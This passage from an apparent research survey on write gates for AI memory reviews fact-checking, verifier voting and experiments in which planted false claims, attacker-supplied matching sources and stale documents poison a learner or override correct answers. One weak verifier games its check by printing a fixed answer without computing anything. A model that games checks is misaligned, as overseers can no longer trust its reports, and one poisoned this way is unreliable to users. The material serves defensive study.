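| MATH-500 | 35.0% | 12.9% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 1.7 points |
| AMC | 50.6% | 10.8% | 48.9% | 50.9% | 2.5 points |
| AIME 2024 | 80.8% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 2.8 points |

Verification changed the fewest labels on AIME, where the majority was wrong most often, so it must have left most of the wrong majority answers there uncorrected. The 5-point gain on AIME, which Liao and colleagues also report as a relative improvement of 31.6%, is one and a half problems out of 30. Several of the other gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The full set of comparisons is stronger evidence, because verified voting beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. It also did better when the researchers trained the model on one problem set and tested it on another.

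The verifier was unreliable. It judged 73 to 75% of solutions correctly, but it passed only 41 to 59% of the correct solutions, and fewer than 40% of the solutions it passed were correct. Most solutions to hard problems are wrong, so a verifier that accepts even a modest share of the wrong ones can pass more wrong solutions than correct ones. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed, and a weight of 2 worked almost as well as a weight of 5.

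Running code accounts for only part of the improvement. When a verifier of the same size judged solutions without running code, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.8% to 18.3%, half the full gain. Liao and colleagues argue that verification matters more than knowledge borrowed from a second model, because the method still helped when each model checked its own solutions. Nearly all the gain remained for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but it shrank from 5 points to 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so that model did benefit from a separate verifier.

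A verifier that is too weak lowers accuracy. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, a model of the same size averaged 14.3% across the three sets, compared with 15.7% for ordinary voting. The verifier often copied the answer it was supposed to check. In one case, it wrote a program that contained only comments about the problem and a command to print "1". The program ran without error and its output matched the answer, although it had calculated nothing.

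The method worked much better on logic puzzles in which each of two characters always lies or always tells the truth. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checked whether they were consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while ordinary voting lowered it to 48.6%. The test covered only one small model and one narrow kind of puzzle, but the result suggests that the method depends heavily on how exact the tool's check of the answer is.

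Checking can also reduce computation. With 16 solutions per problem, verified voting scored 20% on AIME and used about 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64 solutions. With 64 solutions, verified voting used 61% more tokens than ordinary voting with the same number.

### Checking claims against documents

Most claims about the world can't be recomputed, so a system has to compare them with documents. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how FActScore (2023), FacTool (2023) and SAFE (2024) split a text into atomic claims that each make a single point, check every claim against outside sources, and combine the verdicts into a score. A write gate doesn't need the combined score and can decide separately whether to store each claim.

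Niwa and colleagues used the same basic method to build their test:

1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic claims. It replaces pronouns with names, restores missing dates, causes and comparisons, adds necessary context, and checks that each claim is specific enough to verify.
2. A model writes a search query for each claim. Software takes the top 30 results, discards those from outside a list of 1,397 approved domains, and keeps up to 10 pages.
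3. Annotators decide whether the pages support the claim, contradict it or do neither, as of a stated date. In an automatic system, a language model makes this decision.

One answer in the test contained the claims that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money and that the number is 119. The number is right, but the service is free. If the system splits the answer into separate claims, a gate can store the number and reject the claim about the fee.

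*CREDENCE* (2026) compared the same checker with and without splitting claims into parts, on five sets of claims. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims already make only one point each, and by 25.8 points on SciFact, whose scientific claims often combine two or three. However, the overall verdict followed the majority of the parts, so a claim with one false part in three could still pass. A gate that stores the parts separately avoids this.

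Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose information. "The trial ended because the drug was unsafe" might become "the trial ended" and "the drug was unsafe". Both could be true even if the trial ended because its funding ran out. If the gate stores the original sentence, it stores a false explanation that it never checked.

Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a valid memory by mistake, a risk that *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) calls accumulated verification noise. Suppose a memory has ten details, and the verifier passes each correct detail 95% of the time and each false one 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, a fully correct memory passes all ten checks only 60% of the time, and a memory with one false detail passes 13% of the time. The false-accept rate divided by coverage is 0.21, the same as if the verifier had checked only the false detail.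 The other nine checks therefore shrink the store without reducing the proportion of false memories in it. Because the false detail can't be identified in advance, it would be better to judge and store each detail separately.

*DeepFact* (2026) tested automatic checkers on claims from long research reports written by AI agents. The best checker that relied on short search excerpts was 58.5% accurate, at negligible cost. GPT-Researcher, an agent that conducts longer searches, reached 69.1% at about $0.18 a claim. Deeper searches raised its cost to $0.28 a claim, but its accuracy fell to 68.3%. DeepFact's own checker, which searches for specific technical details, reached 83.4%, and checking claims in groups made it much cheaper and only slightly less accurate. Its designers developed the test and the checker together, so an independent test might give a lower figure.

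These accuracy figures don't show how often a checker would accept false claims or reject true ones. The excerpt-based checkers accepted few unsupported claims but rejected many supported ones. General research agents more often accepted pages that covered the right topic without supporting the claim. If DeepFact's checker were equally accurate on true and false claims, and 30% of candidates were false, about 8% of the claims it approved for storage would be false.

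Niwa and colleagues also found that all six language models they tested were less accurate when checking claims that directly answered the user's question than when checking supplementary details. All six did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer sources or several sources. Four open models became less accurate when they could see the original question and answer, so a gate may work better if it presents each claim without the conversation that produced it.

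### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A search may fail to support a claim because the documents contradict it or because they don't settle whether it is true. In Niwa and colleagues' data, the documents supported 929 claims, contradicted 250, and did neither for 559. The search found no page from an approved domain for only 2 of the 1,913 claims, so empty searches were rarely the reason a claim went unsupported.

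A gate that stored only supported claims would reject 809 of these claims, although the annotators found no evidence against 559 of them. It's unclear how many of the 559 were true. If 79% were, the same share as among claims that the evidence could settle, the gate would reject about 440 true claims along with about 120 false ones. The share of true claims may well be lower, because evidence about false claims can be hard to find too.

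DeepFact, following an earlier evaluation, counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". This makes sense for a research report, whose author should have evidence for each claim. In a write gate, it creates a bias against new information, because documents take time to appear and private facts may never reach the web. If a user says a project deadline has moved to November, a web search will almost certainly find no support, and a gate that treats this as a contradiction will keep the old deadline.

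Other systems distinguish unverifiable claims from false ones. *CAAFC* (2026) instructs its checker to label a claim "unverifiable" rather than "false" when the evidence is insufficient, unclear or unrelated. A gate could then accept supported claims, reject contradicted ones and defer the rest. It would still need the dates of the claim and the evidence, because a contradicting page may be out of date.

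### When to check

*PreAct* (2026) describes an agent that turns each successful computer task into a reusable program and checks the program before storing it. The system resets the environment, runs the program again, and stores it only if it reaches the end without error and a separate evaluator confirms that the task is complete. Both conditions matter because a program whose actions had no effect can appear to succeed if the environment still holds the right result from an earlier step. The rerun tests exactly what the agent will later reuse, but it would be unsafe for tasks such as sending a message or charging a card. The evaluator came from the benchmark, and a deployed agent might not have one as good.

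A deferral queue holds a claim outside the usable memory until someone or something can settle it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar principle to self-training, by rewarding a majority answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Without this rule, a common training method pushes hardest towards the weakest majorities. If f is the share of solutions that match the winning answer, each rewarded solution gets a push of

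√((1 − f) / f)

The push is 0.5 at f = 80% and 1.73 at f = 25%, about 3.5 times as strong. Not rewarding weak majorities prevents this, but a strong majority would still be rewarded when it is wrong.

A queue of unresolved claims can become expensive to review. If 32% of claims were unresolved, as in Niwa and colleagues' data, a system that received 1,000 claims a day would defer about 320. Human review at $7.50 per claim would cost $2,400 a day. If reviewers could handle only 200 a day, the queue would grow by 120 claims a day, and the system would have to prioritise some and let others expire. Repeating the same search is unlikely to help unless new documents have appeared, so the system also needs a rule for when to retry.

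Provisional storage makes a claim available immediately but restricts its use. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) does this with records of outside work that it can't verify. The system can display such a record but can't use it to promote another memory, influence learning or authorise an action. This could limit re-entry, where the system's own output returns as apparent confirmation, provided that any summary or file based on the record carries the same restriction. The evidence is thin, because the developers had tried this rule only once, in a demonstration. Provisional storage also suits external memory better than weights, which have no label to mark a fact as provisional, so a system should finish checking a claim before training on it.

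*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes checking a stored memory when an action depends on it, and only if that action changes something or has outside consequences. Suppose a memory has a 10% chance of being false. Acting on it gains 50 units if it is true and loses L if it is false. A check costs 1 unit, catches 80% of false memories and never rejects a true one. The expected results are:

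act without checking = 0.9 × 50 − 0.1L = 45 − 0.1L

check, then act if it passes = 0.9 × 50 − 0.02L − 1 = 44 − 0.02L

Doing nothing gives 0. The agent should act without checking if L is below 12.5, check if L is between 12.5 and 2,200, and decline without checking if L is above 2,200, because even a memory that passed the check would be too risky to use. The same memory can therefore be good enough for a restaurant suggestion but too uncertain for a bank transfer. This approach avoids paying to check memories nobody uses, but it requires a reliable estimate of how likely each memory is to be false.

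## Novelty, contradiction, judge and regression checks compared on one stream of claims

Researchers usually test write gates one at a time, on different claims and models, so the results are hard to compare. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) compared several gates on the same stream of claims, switching each one on or off. The stream contained new facts, false claims and real changes to known facts, and a small model learned from it by updating an adapter.

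| Gate | Question it answers | What it consults |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Is the claim new to the model? | The current model |
| Contradiction score | Does the claim conflict with what the model knew at the start? | The original model |
| Judge | Does a verifier approve the claim? | Another model, with a source if there is one |
| Regression test | Did learning the claim damage unrelated knowledge? | The updated model's answers on known facts |
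| Evidence route | Does a trusted source state the same thing? | The source |

### The stream and the learner

The researchers invented 120 people and gave each a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport, which made 600 facts that no model could already know. They put 400 of these into the stream as true new facts and altered others to make false claims. For false claims about known facts, they used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with altered versions, and kept only facts the model already ranked correctly.

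The standard mixture contained 400 new facts and 171 false claims, with the false claims split evenly between the two kinds, so 30% of the total was false. Later runs added 100 genuine changes, which the researchers made by taking more altered facts from CounterFact and treating the altered value as the new truth.

The main learner was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with its weights frozen and a low-rank adapter on top. Claims arrived in batches of 16. The adapter trained on the accepted ones together with 32 replayed claims, and a penalty kept its predictions close to the original model's. Afterwards, the researchers counted a claim about an invented person as absorbed if its value was the model's top choice among the 12 to 18 possible values, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. For real facts, they checked whether the model now preferred the altered value to the true one.

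### Selecting by surprise

Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the claimed answer:

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, such as "The profession of this person is", and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. The gate accepts a claim if s is above 1, which means the answer's tokens have an average probability below about 37%. A false claim about a known fact nearly always passes, because the model assigns the false answer a low probability.

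The rule comes from work on forgetting. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) stored the most surprising training examples and replayed them while the model learned later tasks. On a long series of language tasks, this gave a final accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for randomly chosen examples. Training a fast adapter and answering with a slow running average of it raised accuracy to 75.1%. *Titans* (2025) uses a related measure of surprise to control what a memory module stores. *SAGE* (2026) applies a novelty test to external memory. It adds clearly new facts, skips redundant ones and sends ambiguous cases to a language model.

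Hazard and colleagues used their method to choose which examples from ordinary task datasets to rehearse. Metales and Grabenheinrich used a simplified version of it to choose which incoming claims to learn. Their results therefore show what the simplified method does in an unfiltered stream, and they aren't evidence against replaying surprising examples from clean data.

Choosing claims by surprise did not protect the model in that stream. It absorbed 99.5% of the false claims about known facts, compared with 88.9% when it trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims from each batch. When answering freely, it stated 98% of these falsehoods. Under either rule, about 25% of the claims it trained on were false, the same share as in the stream.

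Surprise may do worse than this in practice, because almost every claim in the experiment was unfamiliar and the gate had few familiar truths to skip. Suppose instead that 30% of incoming claims are false and half of the true ones are already known. A surprise gate that accepts every unfamiliar claim then has a false-accept rate of 100% and a coverage of 50%, and contamination rises from 30% to 46%. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) found a similar effect in ordinary classification tasks. With 10% of the labels corrupted, selecting examples by high loss picked far more corrupted ones than random selection did.

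Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, found much the same with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and short science passages. The surprise check flagged all 20 real recent discoveries and all 20 fabrications, and the two groups differed in average surprise by only 0.12 standard deviations. The difference was small partly because Choi wrote the fabrications to be as surprising as the discoveries. The model then questioned itself about each flagged passage, and its answers passed every check for 14 of the 20 discoveries and 13 of the 19 fabrications that Choi could test. All 19 of those fabrications contributed something to the training data.

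### Rolling back after a regression test

A regression test checks a model for damage after it has learned. In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) limited how much forgetting each adapter update could cause, measured by lost accuracy, lost confidence or drift from the original model's predictions. If an update exceeded the limit, the system searched for the largest scaled-down version that stayed within it, and rejected the update if even the smallest allowed version failed. They tested this on eight updates in a row but did not check whether the updates were true.

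Metales and Grabenheinrich built a statistical version as their main safety check. After each batch, the system measures how far the model's preference for the true answer has weakened on up to 200 unrelated known facts. It then calculates

Λ = (δ/σ²) × [Σdᵢ − n(μ + δ/2)]

where dᵢ is the loss on fact i, n is the number of facts checked so far and σ² is the variance of the losses. The average loss under harmless learning is μ, which they set at 0.446, and δ is the extra loss that counts as harm, set at 0.203. If Λ reaches 2.77, the system restores the adapter to its state before the batch. If Λ falls to −1.56, the update stays. Suppose the average loss is 0.75 and the variance is 1. After 50 facts Λ is 2.06, so the test continues, and after 75 it is 3.08, so the system rolls the batch back.

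They combined the test with a simulated judge of varying accuracy.

| Judge accuracy | Rollbacks per run | Contamination, no test | Contamination, with test | New facts learned, no test | New facts learned, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

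The rollbacks slowed learning and left contamination unchanged. Each one discarded the true claims in a batch along with the false ones. The test had little to detect, because a false claim about one fact hardly changed the model's answers about unrelated facts. The researchers also tried a simplified version of STABLE, which learned 17% of new facts and kept 90% of old ones. A system with no gate and no replay did about the same (19% and 92%), so this comparison provides little evidence about the original method.

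In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) found that the damage can spread further. They taught facts to GPT-2 and GPT-J, both older models, and then trained them on claims that contradicted some of those facts. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60% after only 10 to 100 contradictions. Damage on that scale would set off a regression test. Metales and Grabenheinrich's replay and their penalty for drifting from the original model may have prevented such damage. Even so, a test that reacts to contradictions would also roll back updates about facts that have genuinely changed.

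A suite of questions close to each new claim might work better than a fixed suite of unrelated ones. Sun and colleagues found that improbable words leak into answers on the same theme, which suggests testing with questions on that theme, but Metales and Grabenheinrich didn't test such a suite.

### The contradiction score

The contradiction score compares the claim with the answer the original model would have given:

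g = s₀(claim) − s₀(model's own answer)

Both surprises are computed with the model as it was before any updates. The gate holds a claim back if g is 6 or more, meaning the claim's tokens are on average at most about 1/400 as probable as those of the model's own answer. Suppose the model gives "French" a 90% probability as an actress's mother tongue and "Italian" 0.1%. The claim that it was Italian scores 6.9 − 0.1 = 6.8, so the gate holds it back. For an invented person, the model's best guess might have a probability of 10% and the claimed value 1%. That claim scores 2.3 and passes, whether it is true or false.

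In a pilot, the researchers computed the score with the current adapter instead of the original model, and the gate held back 46% of true claims because the adapter had become overconfident in patterns it had just learned. Switching to the original model solved this, which is direct evidence for keeping a frozen copy as a gate's reference.

With this gate and no judge, the model absorbed 24% of the false claims about known facts, down from nearly all. The researchers measured how well the score separates different kinds of claim using AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one.

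| False claims | True claims | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| About known facts | New facts | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| About invented people | New facts | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| About known facts | Genuine changes | 0.53 |

The ranges cover three learners, with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B added to the original. The last figure is for Qwen2.5-1.5B alone.

At the threshold of 6, the gate held back 76% of false claims about known facts and 27% of true new claims, which cut the ratio of false to true claims to about a third of its original value. Lowering the threshold to 4 held back 92% of the false claims but 42% of the true new ones. The gate barely distinguished genuine changes from falsehoods, since it held back 75% of the changes and 77% of the falsehoods.

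That failure follows from how the researchers built the stream. They drew the false claims and the genuine changes from the same altered facts, so the two differed only in which ones the researchers had decided were true in the experiment's world. That decision can't be inferred from the sentence or the model's weights, so any gate that uses only those two things must score close to 0.5. Changes in the real world may be somewhat easier to recognise, since a new minister is more likely to be a politician than a randomly chosen name is. But a plausible claim can still be false, and the other gates have the same limitation, because a claim can be new, contradict the model and leave unrelated knowledge intact whether or not it is true.

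Even the AUC of about 0.8 for new facts needs careful interpretation, because the original model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim, did about as well (0.80 to 0.88). The score therefore mostly detects whether a claim concerns something the model already knows. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and gradients to sort facts into new, familiar and conflicting, and reached about 95% accuracy. Their new facts also involved made-up names, which may have made the sorting easier. A classifier that detects conflict still can't tell whether the claim or the model is right.

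### What the judges accepted

With an oracle as the judge, the model learned 86% of new facts and kept 98% of old ones, compared with 80% and 93% using surprise alone. When the researchers replaced the oracle with a simulated judge that made mistakes, the model absorbed nearly every false claim the judge approved and few others, so a judge protects the learner about as well as it can detect false claims.

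Unlike the simulated judge, real judges were not equally likely to err on true and false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had sources for half of the invented people, approved about 2 of roughly 170 false claims in each run but rejected about half of the true new facts, almost exactly those without a source. The researchers then tried two local models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

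| Claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Genuine change, with source | 30% | 40% |
| Genuine change, no source | 4% | 1% |

The zeros for unsourced new facts are partly due to the prompt. Each judge had to act as a strict fact-checker and answer "True" or "False", and could not defer a claim for lack of evidence.

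The low figures for sourced changes are harder to excuse, since the prompt stated that any source given was correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in 13 judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked each judge to grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a reference that contradicted what the judge believed. On science questions with randomly swapped references, accuracy fell by 48.7 points for GPT-4o and 49.3 for Qwen-3-30B. The loss nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's belief, which is good evidence that the belief caused it.

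Stronger judges may do much better. On the same questions, a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost 13.8 points and GPT-5 lost only 2.3. Grading an answer against a reference is easier than deciding whether a claim is true, but a good current judge would probably accept more than phi4's 30%.

Placing the contradiction score before the judge reduced the number of claims to judge by 43%, but about 180 claims per run still ended up waiting for review. The researchers didn't measure the burden this created. The score and the judge may also miss some of the same falsehoods. The score would have held back 77% of all false claims about known facts, but only 62% of those that the real judges approved. This evidence is weak because the 62% figure is based on only 28 distinct claims.

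### The evidence route

To recover genuine changes, the researchers added a way to bypass both gates. If the contradiction score holds a claim back but a trusted source gives the same value, the system learns the claim without sending it to the judge. The table shows the results when half of the claims have sources and the simulated judge is 90% accurate.

| Gates | Judge | Genuine changes learned | New facts learned | Contamination |
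|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | Simulated | 90% | 81% | 4.4% |
| Judge and contradiction score | Simulated | 24% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Both, with evidence route | Simulated | 62% | 72% | 2.4% |
| Judge only | phi4 | 19% | 55% | 2.3% |
| Judge and contradiction score | phi4 | 7% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Both, with evidence route | phi4 | 47% | 54% | 0.9% |

The route helps most with a real judge, because it lets through sourced changes that the judge tends to reject. With phi4 as the judge, it more than doubled the number of changes learned and still produced the lowest contamination. Learning these changes reduced the share of old facts the model kept by about three to four percentage points compared with not using the route.

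No false claim entered through the route in these runs because the researchers gave no false claim a matching source. When they then gave one to 10% of the false claims about known facts, contamination rose from 2.3% to 3.5%. At 30% it reached 6.5%, worse than the 4.1% with the judge alone, and the model ended up preferring 29% of those false claims instead of 8%. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 30% results suggests that contamination would match that of the judge alone at about 14%.

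The researchers describe the matching sources as an attacker's work, but a website that unknowingly repeats a common mistake, or a page that copies it, would have the same effect. Outdated sources did less harm. When 30% of the sourced changes also had a source stating the old value, no false claims got in, but the share of changes learned fell from 63% to 48%.

### From planted falsehoods to ordinary mistakes

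The experiment is reported in a preprint by two researchers at one company, caaise GmbH, and searches in October 2026 found no independent replication or reply. The researchers fixed the contradiction threshold before the later runs, and the main pattern held for all three learners, so they probably did not tune the result to one model. But none of the learners had more than 3 billion parameters, and every claim was a single short fact. Recall also dropped when facts were reworded. With the oracle, the model recalled 86% of new facts in the original wording and 62% in paraphrase.

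The false claims are the least realistic part of the experiment. Ordinary mistakes, such as a date off by a year or a predecessor's name, tend to be more plausible to the model than altered CounterFact entries, so they would probably get lower contradiction scores. A test of an attacker who submits only low-scoring falsehoods gives some idea of the effect. About 23% of the false claims about known facts scored below 6, and 11.5% of these passed both the score and phi4, compared with 2.6% of the full set. Plausible human errors could therefore pass these gates more often than the main results suggest. The stream also included none of the learner's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the gates would handle the learner's errors when they return as new claims.

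## Telling a changed fact from a false one

The contradiction score in the last experiment held back genuine changes about as often as falsehoods, because both conflicted with what the model had learned. Dates can distinguish many of these changes from falsehoods. "Luis Enrique coaches Paris Saint-Germain" was false in 2022 and true in 2024, so a system that stores the sentence without a date omits part of the fact.

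Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat a fact as a function of time. Each fact is a list of holders with a start and an end, and the right answer for a date t is the holder for whom

start ≤ t < end

For the coaching post at Paris Saint-Germain (PSG), a French football club, the recent part of the list is:

| Coach | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Tuchel | Mid-2018 | December 2020 |
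| Mauricio Pochettino | January 2021 | July 2022 |
| Christophe Galtier | July 2022 | July 2023 |
| Luis Enrique | July 2023 | Still in post in April 2026 |

Suppose an assistant's memory has one undated entry, which names Galtier as PSG's coach, and four claims arrive in April 2026:

- The club's website reports that Luis Enrique became coach in July 2023. This is a genuine change.
- A page written in 2019 names Tuchel as the coach. This claim is stale.
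- A new article announces that Slaven Bilić, who has never coached PSG, has taken over. This is a fabrication.
- A new article mentions that Pochettino coached the team in 2021. This is true, but about another date.

All four name someone other than Galtier, so a gate that checks only for contradiction can't tell them apart. Only the first should change the assistant's answer about the current coach. Even then, Galtier's entry remains true for the period it describes, which is why logicians distinguish updating a belief after the world changes from revising one that was wrong all along.

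### How models settle conflicts with what they have learned

A model usually accepts a single document that contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film, and put one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second version, the model first answered the question itself and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

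In the second version, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known than when it was obscure. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of questions about the least popular subjects but only 53.8% of those about the most popular. Instructions had a larger effect. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to rely on the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

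Part of the difference between the two versions may come from the warning about disagreement rather than from answering first. Either way, a gate that has the model give its own answer before seeing the claim would probably reject more falsehoods. It would also reject more genuine changes, because the model may stick to an outdated answer.

Models are more likely to accept a supplied claim when it is written plausibly. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models, replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. This made every model more likely to give the supplied answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models kept their learned answers more often, but the wording of the question could matter more than size. Rewording the question alone changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on learned knowledge by 95 points, so rates measured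 with one prompt, including those above, may not hold for another.

The evidence on repetition is more limited. Jeripity Venkata cites an older study in which models that received 50 to 100 passages fell back on their learned answers less than 3.6% of the time. A large volume of text can therefore override a learned answer, and an outdated page copied across many websites might do the same.

Models may also be most resistant to new information about the facts that change most often. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to a contradicting document better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata, however, found that only popularity was a useful predictor. Both results may be right, because his questions were about films and books, where frequent edits to a database entry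 rarely mean that the fact itself has changed.

A system can also retrieve two passages that disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the prompt. A memory that lists its entries from oldest to newest could therefore lead a model to favour the outdated one. Seeing both passages still helped older models in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They kept a correct answer less than 20% of the time when they saw only a false passage, and did much better when they saw a correct passage beside it. They also recognised misinformation more easily when it included dates, but the researchers had set those dates in the future, which may have given the false passages away.

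Most of these experiments used invented falsehoods. One reason is that tests built on real changes expire as newer models learn the updates, as *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) points out. But an invented change is a false claim, so testing with one measures whether a model follows a document and can't show whether it recognises a real change.

### Outdated documents that override correct answers

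Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, used real changes instead. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with an official source for the old position and the new one. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance narrowed this advice. The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then checked whether an outdated document made it answer incorrectly.

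On the medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B, even with no instruction to trust it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a better model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a separate stress test. But ignoring documents would be a poor remedy, because up-to-date ones corrected 97 to 100% of the medical answers that six open models had got wrong.

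Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could use dates. For each of 50 reversals, they showed each model the old document twice, changing only the date of the question. The document still applied on the first date but had lapsed by the second. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave the old answer on the first date than on the second. A model that always switched correctly would score 100.

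| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates, and the larger models did this almost perfectly. Obtaining the end date is harder, because a document rarely gives the date its advice will lapse. The system has to add that date later, when it learns of the replacement.

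Ranking search results partly by date helps less. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that combined relevance with recency. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### Detecting outdated knowledge inside a model

When new information contradicts a model, the model may be out of date. Its confidence doesn't reveal this, because it can recall a former coach as fluently as a current one. Elbadry and colleagues looked for another signal in six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. Llama-2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named Tuchel as PSG's coach in 2026.

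For each model, the researchers trained a probe on the internal activations at the start of the answer to predict whether the fact had changed since the model's training cutoff, the latest date its training data covers. At first the probes did suspiciously well because they could use the year stated in the question, and only questions about years after the cutoff could involve a changed fact. The researchers then used only questions about those later years and tested the probes on facts that weren't in the probes' training data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, while methods based on confidence or general correctness stayed near chance, averaging between 0.49 and 0.57. A filter that flagged the most uncertain answers missed 55% of the answers that named someone who had left the post before the cutoff.

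The researchers also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs identical questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. Luis Enrique's appointment in July 2023, for example, came after Llama-2's cutoff but before Llama 3.1's cutoff in December 2023. Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score in 97.5 to 99.8% of comparisons. A probe that responded only to the difficulty or wording of a question should have scored both models alike.

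This comparison is weaker than it looks because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Llama-2's probe could have learned to associate 2023 with change while Llama 3.1's did not. The year may also have improved results in the main test, since later years leave more time for a fact to change.

No model can know about events after its training, so the probe must detect something that tends to accompany change. When Elbadry and colleagues amplified a related direction in the activations, the model's answer became less likely and other holders of the post often became more likely. This also happened with answers that were correct or made up, so they concluded that the direction reflects competition between possible holders. The probe may be detecting the same competition, since a post with many past holders would produce more of it, and such posts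 also change often.

A gate could use the probe to decide when the model's objection to a claim deserves little weight. But the probe evaluates the model's own answer rather than the claim, so it would give the same score whether the claim named Luis Enrique or Bilić. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, and nobody has shown that it works on frontier models or on slower changes, such as shifts in scientific opinion.

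### Old and new facts in the same weights

A model may also have learned the newer fact and still answer with the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this in four open base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. They asked each question once without a date and once with a date from the new holder's time in office. They counted a conflict when the model ranked the old name higher without the date and the new name higher with it. To exclude cases where the model had barely learned the new fact, they also required the new name to have an average token probability of at least about 5% when the question included the date.

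Among the changes that met this requirement, 4.1 to 10.3% produced a conflict, depending on the model. The rate was highest for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Putting a short date before the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts, while asking for the "current, most up-to-date fact" did so in only 15 to 42%.

These conflicts explain only a small part of the problem. The models preferred the older name for 53 to 54% of all changes, and the counts imply that only about 2 to 13% of those preferences met the researchers' test for knowing both names. Hossain and colleagues also compared the probabilities of two supplied names, because the base models often failed to name anyone when writing freely. Question format can affect the results of other models too. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites evidence that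 models often choose the current answer from a list but give an outdated one in free text.

Hossain and colleagues couldn't detect the conflicts automatically. Their probe's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, far below the results that Elbadry and colleagues reported. But the two probes had different tasks. Elbadry's looked for facts that had changed after training, while Hossain's looked for cases where the model already held a newer fact but didn't prefer it. These cases were also rare, so Hossain's probe had few examples to learn from. It's unclear whether Elbadry's probe would do as well on this harder task.

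The finding applies to any gate that compares a claim with the model's own answer. If the question is who coaches PSG, with no date, the model may give a former coach's name and make a true claim look false. The question should include the claim's date. Training examples should also include dates, because in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the models that learned replaced facts continued to accept both the old and new answers.

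### What a gate needs to know

The four PSG claims show why a gate needs several pieces of information. The first is a source's publication date, which limits what its author could have known. A page from 2019 can't be evidence about who coaches PSG in 2026. But if the gate always favored the latest publication, the new article about Pochettino would lead it to replace the current coach with him.

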